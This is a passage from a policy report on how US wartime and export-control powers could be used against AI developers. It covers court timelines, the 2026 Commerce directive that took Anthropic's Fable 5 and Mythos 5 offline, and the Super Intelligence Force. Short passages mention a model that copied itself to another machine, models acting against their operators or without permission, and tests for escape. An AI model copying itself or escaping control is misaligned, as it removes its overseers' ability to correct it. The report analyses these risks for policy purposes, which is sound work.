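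If the company settled by signing a new contract, there would be no dispute left for a federal court to decide. Members of the public might fear the altered model, but they would struggle to show that it had injured them, if they even knew about it. Anthropic's case reached the courts because Anthropic refused and the government then punished it by other means. Jackson described a similar pattern in 1952, when he wrote that presidents had prudently avoided relying on their vaguest powers in ways that would provoke a test in court.

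### How quickly each limit would bind

| When | What a court could do | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Within days or a few weeks | Block an order with an obvious legal defect, or pause one until a hearing | Steel: 22 days from seizure to injunction, which an appeals court suspended the same day. Anthropic: 17 days from lawsuit to injunction in California |
| Within months | Decide whether the Act covers retraining, licensing or other disputed demands | Steel: 55 days from seizure to Supreme Court ruling. Anthropic: 171 days from lawsuit to judgment in California, 200 in Washington |
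| Probably after the war | Decide what the government owes | Gold mines: about 16 years from closure to Supreme Court ruling |

The limits that courts could enforce within days are mostly formal. A judge could quickly see that the Act had expired, that a rated order had no delivery date, or that the president had rationed accelerators in the civilian market without the required findings. But officials could correct most of these defects and issue a new order the same week. A temporary restraining order against a demand to retrain a model would help a developer more, but it would be harder to get because the judge would have to take a view on the disputed law during the fighting.

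Rulings on that law would take months, and an order might stay in force in the meantime. The government collected more than $200 billion in tariffs before the Supreme Court struck them down, according to The Regulatory Review. Courts cannot undo a deployment the way they can order the government to refund money. A developer can train a large model in about a month, so it might train several more before a decision that took 171 days. That decision might come too late for the model in dispute, though it would still govern the next order.

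## What has the government demanded when it used its powers over developers?

The law would let a wartime president push a developer to do either less safety testing or more, so much would depend on what his officials wanted. The best evidence of that is the Trump administration's conduct in 2025 and 2026. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply its model without restrictions. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two newer Anthropic models, then restored it after the company added safeguards.

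### A plan for military computing in an emergency

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Much of it concerns removing regulation, building data centers and selling American AI abroad, but it also recommends that the Pentagon seek agreements with cloud companies and other operators "to codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency" (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The aim is for the Pentagon to be ready to use AI fully in "a significant conflict".

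The recommendation proposes contracts that officials would still have to negotiate, so it does not itself oblige any company to do anything. Such a contract could do much of what a priority order does, but faster. For example, a company could promise a fixed number of machines within two days. The promise would also make it much harder for a developer that had never rented out bare accelerators to refuse to supply them.

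Safety testing could benefit from such an agreement if somebody raised it, but the plan's recommendation on computing does not mention testing. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 accelerators might offer 30,000 in an emergency on condition that the Pentagon never claimed the 5,000 the developer uses for tests. The developer would have more bargaining power before a war than during one. It would also want the contract to define "national emergency", because many such emergencies are in force at any time.

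Elsewhere the plan does recommend research on how models work, how to control them and how to make them withstand attack. The stated reason is partly military, since unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work where lives depend on them. The plan also recommends that officials help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal insiders.

### Early access, if the developer agrees

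President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (the newsletter binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI. On 2 June he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its opening credits that lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

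The order concentrates on cyberattacks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it gave the Treasury 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities, working with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. These agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model crosses the threshold, and may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the government gets this access before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners could include operators of critical infrastructure, so that they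 can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

Developers do not have to take part in the government's review of AI models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's disclaimer that the relevant section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* adds that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers still choose their release dates.

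Several law firms doubt the arrangement will stay so mild. Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial machinery it creates, with benchmarks run by the NSA and a review period managed by the government. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the arrangement could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. WilmerHale's lawyers expect some of its terms to appear in procurement standards and contracts.

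With this machinery in place, a president who wanted compulsory tests in a war would already have benchmarks and people who knew how to run them. The disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorizes, so it would not stop him from using another law. For example, he could demand test results under section 705 of the Defense Production Act or make testing a condition of receiving scarce chips. Benchmarks of cyber ability would show officials what a model could do to a computer network, but not whether it was likely to do so unprompted.

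### The letter that took two models offline

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the administration stopped relying on developers' consent. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, Anthropic had widely released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, that week. The company had kept Mythos to a small group because of the model's cyber abilities.

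Officials worried about reported ways to get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Commerce used an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. These regulations normally work through public lists and rules, but an "is informed" letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the priority-order system, confidentially tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular Chinese customers. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in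 the world.

Because the directive was so broad, Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to check each user's citizenship or residence status, which online services rarely do. The directive also took effect immediately, as the Free Press Journal reported, so the company had no time to build such a check. Anthropic disabled both models late the same day, according to Kahn (2026).

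No tool under the Defense Production Act has worked on an AI developer nearly that fast. In the earlier case of a model that had copied itself to another machine, officials had trouble finding a power under the Act that would stop its release within ten days, but Commerce could have sent an "is informed" letter that afternoon. Commerce could also still send such a letter if Congress let the Act lapse, because the letter rests on a different statute.

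However, Americans lost access in June as a side effect. A developer that had verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving them, and as more companies build such checks, a letter like this will do less to stop a release. It also would not prevent a company's American staff from running the model internally, where a model that copies itself could cause trouble even without customers.

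### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cites two legal authorities, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both a poor fit. The first is a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter also covered British and Japanese users, and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

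Neither authority settles whether using a model counts as receiving an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" technology or source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

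The government's best reply is that supplying a model's answers might amount to releasing the model, if enough answers can reproduce much of it. In a process called distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, copies its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds that the regulations do not treat sharing the version of an ordinary program that computers run as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

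Rozenshtein has suggested a different theory, that a single answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Commerce might have avoided the problem by adding the models to its public control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category for model weights.

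The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to rule.

A war with China would only partly strengthen the government's position. The rule on military-intelligence uses would fit Chinese users well but British users no better than before, and the doubt about releases would remain. The government would have a stronger case for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights themselves, because access to weights probably is a release. A letter limited to those employees could remove both allied and Chinese researchers from a developer's safety team, without the declared war or invasion that the Alien Enemy Act requires.

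### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected government organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

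This is the clearest case so far of a compulsory national-security power leading a developer to strengthen its safeguards, and it took 18 days. It is strong evidence that officials in a hurry do not always want fewer limits, because these officials were willing to take an American company's best public model off the market during a race with China.

This case is weaker evidence that such powers produce good safety rules, because Commerce set no public standard that another developer could follow. Lutnick also used "alignment" to mean alignment with American interests, whereas AI researchers usually use the word to mean that a model reliably does what its developers intend. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process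 that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security warns that Commerce may have only private, one-off directives to work with unless the government considers broader safety rules.

Officials cleared Mythos for selected government users four days before they lifted the controls on either model for everyone else. This order suggests that they were more worried about hostile users than about the model acting against its operators.

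Some observers suspected a different motive, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few months earlier and Commerce did not restrict any competitor's model. The February threat and the June letter were both directed at Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether they reflect general policy or a quarrel with one company.

### Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force

In July 2026, press accounts claimed that the White House was approving who could get access to advanced models through a program called Gold Eagle, which the White House denied. If the accounts were right, officials had turned the choice of trusted partners, which the June order describes as voluntary cooperation, into something close to a licensing requirement for users. The denial makes the accounts too uncertain to rely on heavily.

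On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI, to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists three other leaders: Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, who ran the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Ferguson's role could be useful because the Attorney General must consult the commission's chairman before approving a voluntary agreement under section 708.

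The president did not say what powers the Force would have, as The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes. Under its charter, which Cybernews describes from a Wall Street Journal report, the Force is to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing authorities, which would include the Defense Production Act if Congress renews it. The Force has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Clayton also expects to explore what Congress might do.

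So far the Force appears to have worked by persuasion. On 3 December its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that had signed the White House accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The controls should keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". The accord remains voluntary, but Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that commitments like these can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

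The Justice Department has set up its own task force as the Force's main contact within the department. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the founding memorandum as addressing foreign states, international criminal groups, fraudsters and other lawbreakers who misuse AI, rather than dangers from the models themselves.

The NSA may have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. On 2 December the agency warned that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. A joint statement with two other agencies said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had made the request some weeks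 earlier, and had asked the companies to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this. If the report is true, American officials requested a pause in one kind of AI research, but did not order it, while warning about competition with China.

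### What officials wanted each time

| Date | Demand | Could a company refuse? | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Agreements for priority military access to computing | Yes | More military use |
| February 2026 | Claude for the Pentagon without usage limits | Yes, but Anthropic was blacklisted for it | More military use |
| 2 June 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access to new models | Yes | Preventing misuse in cyberattacks |
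| 12 June 2026 | No foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Keeping capability from rivals, on the letter's legal grounds; preventing misuse, judging by the remedy |
| July 2026, disputed | White House approval of users through Gold Eagle | Unclear | Preventing misuse or keeping capability from rivals |
| Late 2026, unconfirmed | A pause in cryptography research | Yes, in form | Preventing misuse and keeping capability from rivals |
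| December 2026 | Auditors and internal controls under the accord | Yes | Partly preventing loss of control |

In February and June 2026, officials demanded a model with fewer limits for the armed forces and a model with more limits for everyone else. These demands are compatible, since an order for one version need not affect the other.

The administration used or threatened compulsion to obtain AI for military use and to keep dangerous abilities from outsiders. It accepted promises from developers on loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. The law did not force that choice, since President Biden had used the Act in 2023 to require developers to report the results of tests for self-replication.

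### Which aims a war with China would strengthen

A war would strengthen the demand for military use. The Action Plan proposed priority access to computing with such a conflict in mind, and a Pentagon that threatened a supplier in peacetime would be unlikely to show more restraint in wartime. The best counterargument is that officers might become more cautious after a model failed in combat, but that would lead them to demand more reliable models, and probably not to use fewer of them.

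Keeping AI capabilities from China would also become more urgent. An order to protect model weights against theft would help the public as well as the armed forces, because thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards. But broad restrictions on foreigners could stop allied governments and foreign experts from testing American models. The United States would need its allies in a war with China, so officials would have good reason to write narrower letters than the one in June, though they might not take the time to do so.

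It is less clear whether war would lead to stronger safeguards against misuse. Chinese hackers could use an American company's public model to attack American power grids, and safeguards on the public version are a cheap defense. But hospitals, banks and grid operators need the same abilities to find and repair their own weaknesses, and safeguards that block hackers may block them too. Giving only selected users full access would address both concerns, and the June order's trusted partners are already a step in that direction. A wartime government would probably choose who could use the strongest models and limit the versions open to everyone else.

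Loss of control is the concern a wartime government is least likely to prioritize, though there is a serious argument that it should. A military model that acted without permission might damage American networks or attack a target in mainland China that the president had deliberately spared. The Action Plan already treats unpredictability as an obstacle to military use. An official who took that seriously would want models tested for disobedience before deployment, and could require the tests in a priority order.

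But the administration also fears losing its lead. Trump called off the May signing for that reason, though even the order he signed in June only invited developers to cooperate. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". In a war, the harm from a delay for testing would be visible within days, while the danger it was meant to prevent might never appear. Officials would therefore probably prioritize preventing loss of control only after a frightening incident, or when the same test also showed whether a weapon would work.

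That ranking could affect a developer's testing even if no order mentioned it. Suppose the hypothetical company uses half of its 5,000 testing accelerators to test for misuse and half to test for loss of control, and a military order takes 2,500 of them. If its managers followed the priorities officials had shown so far, they would keep the accelerators that test for misuse and give up those that check whether the model can escape.
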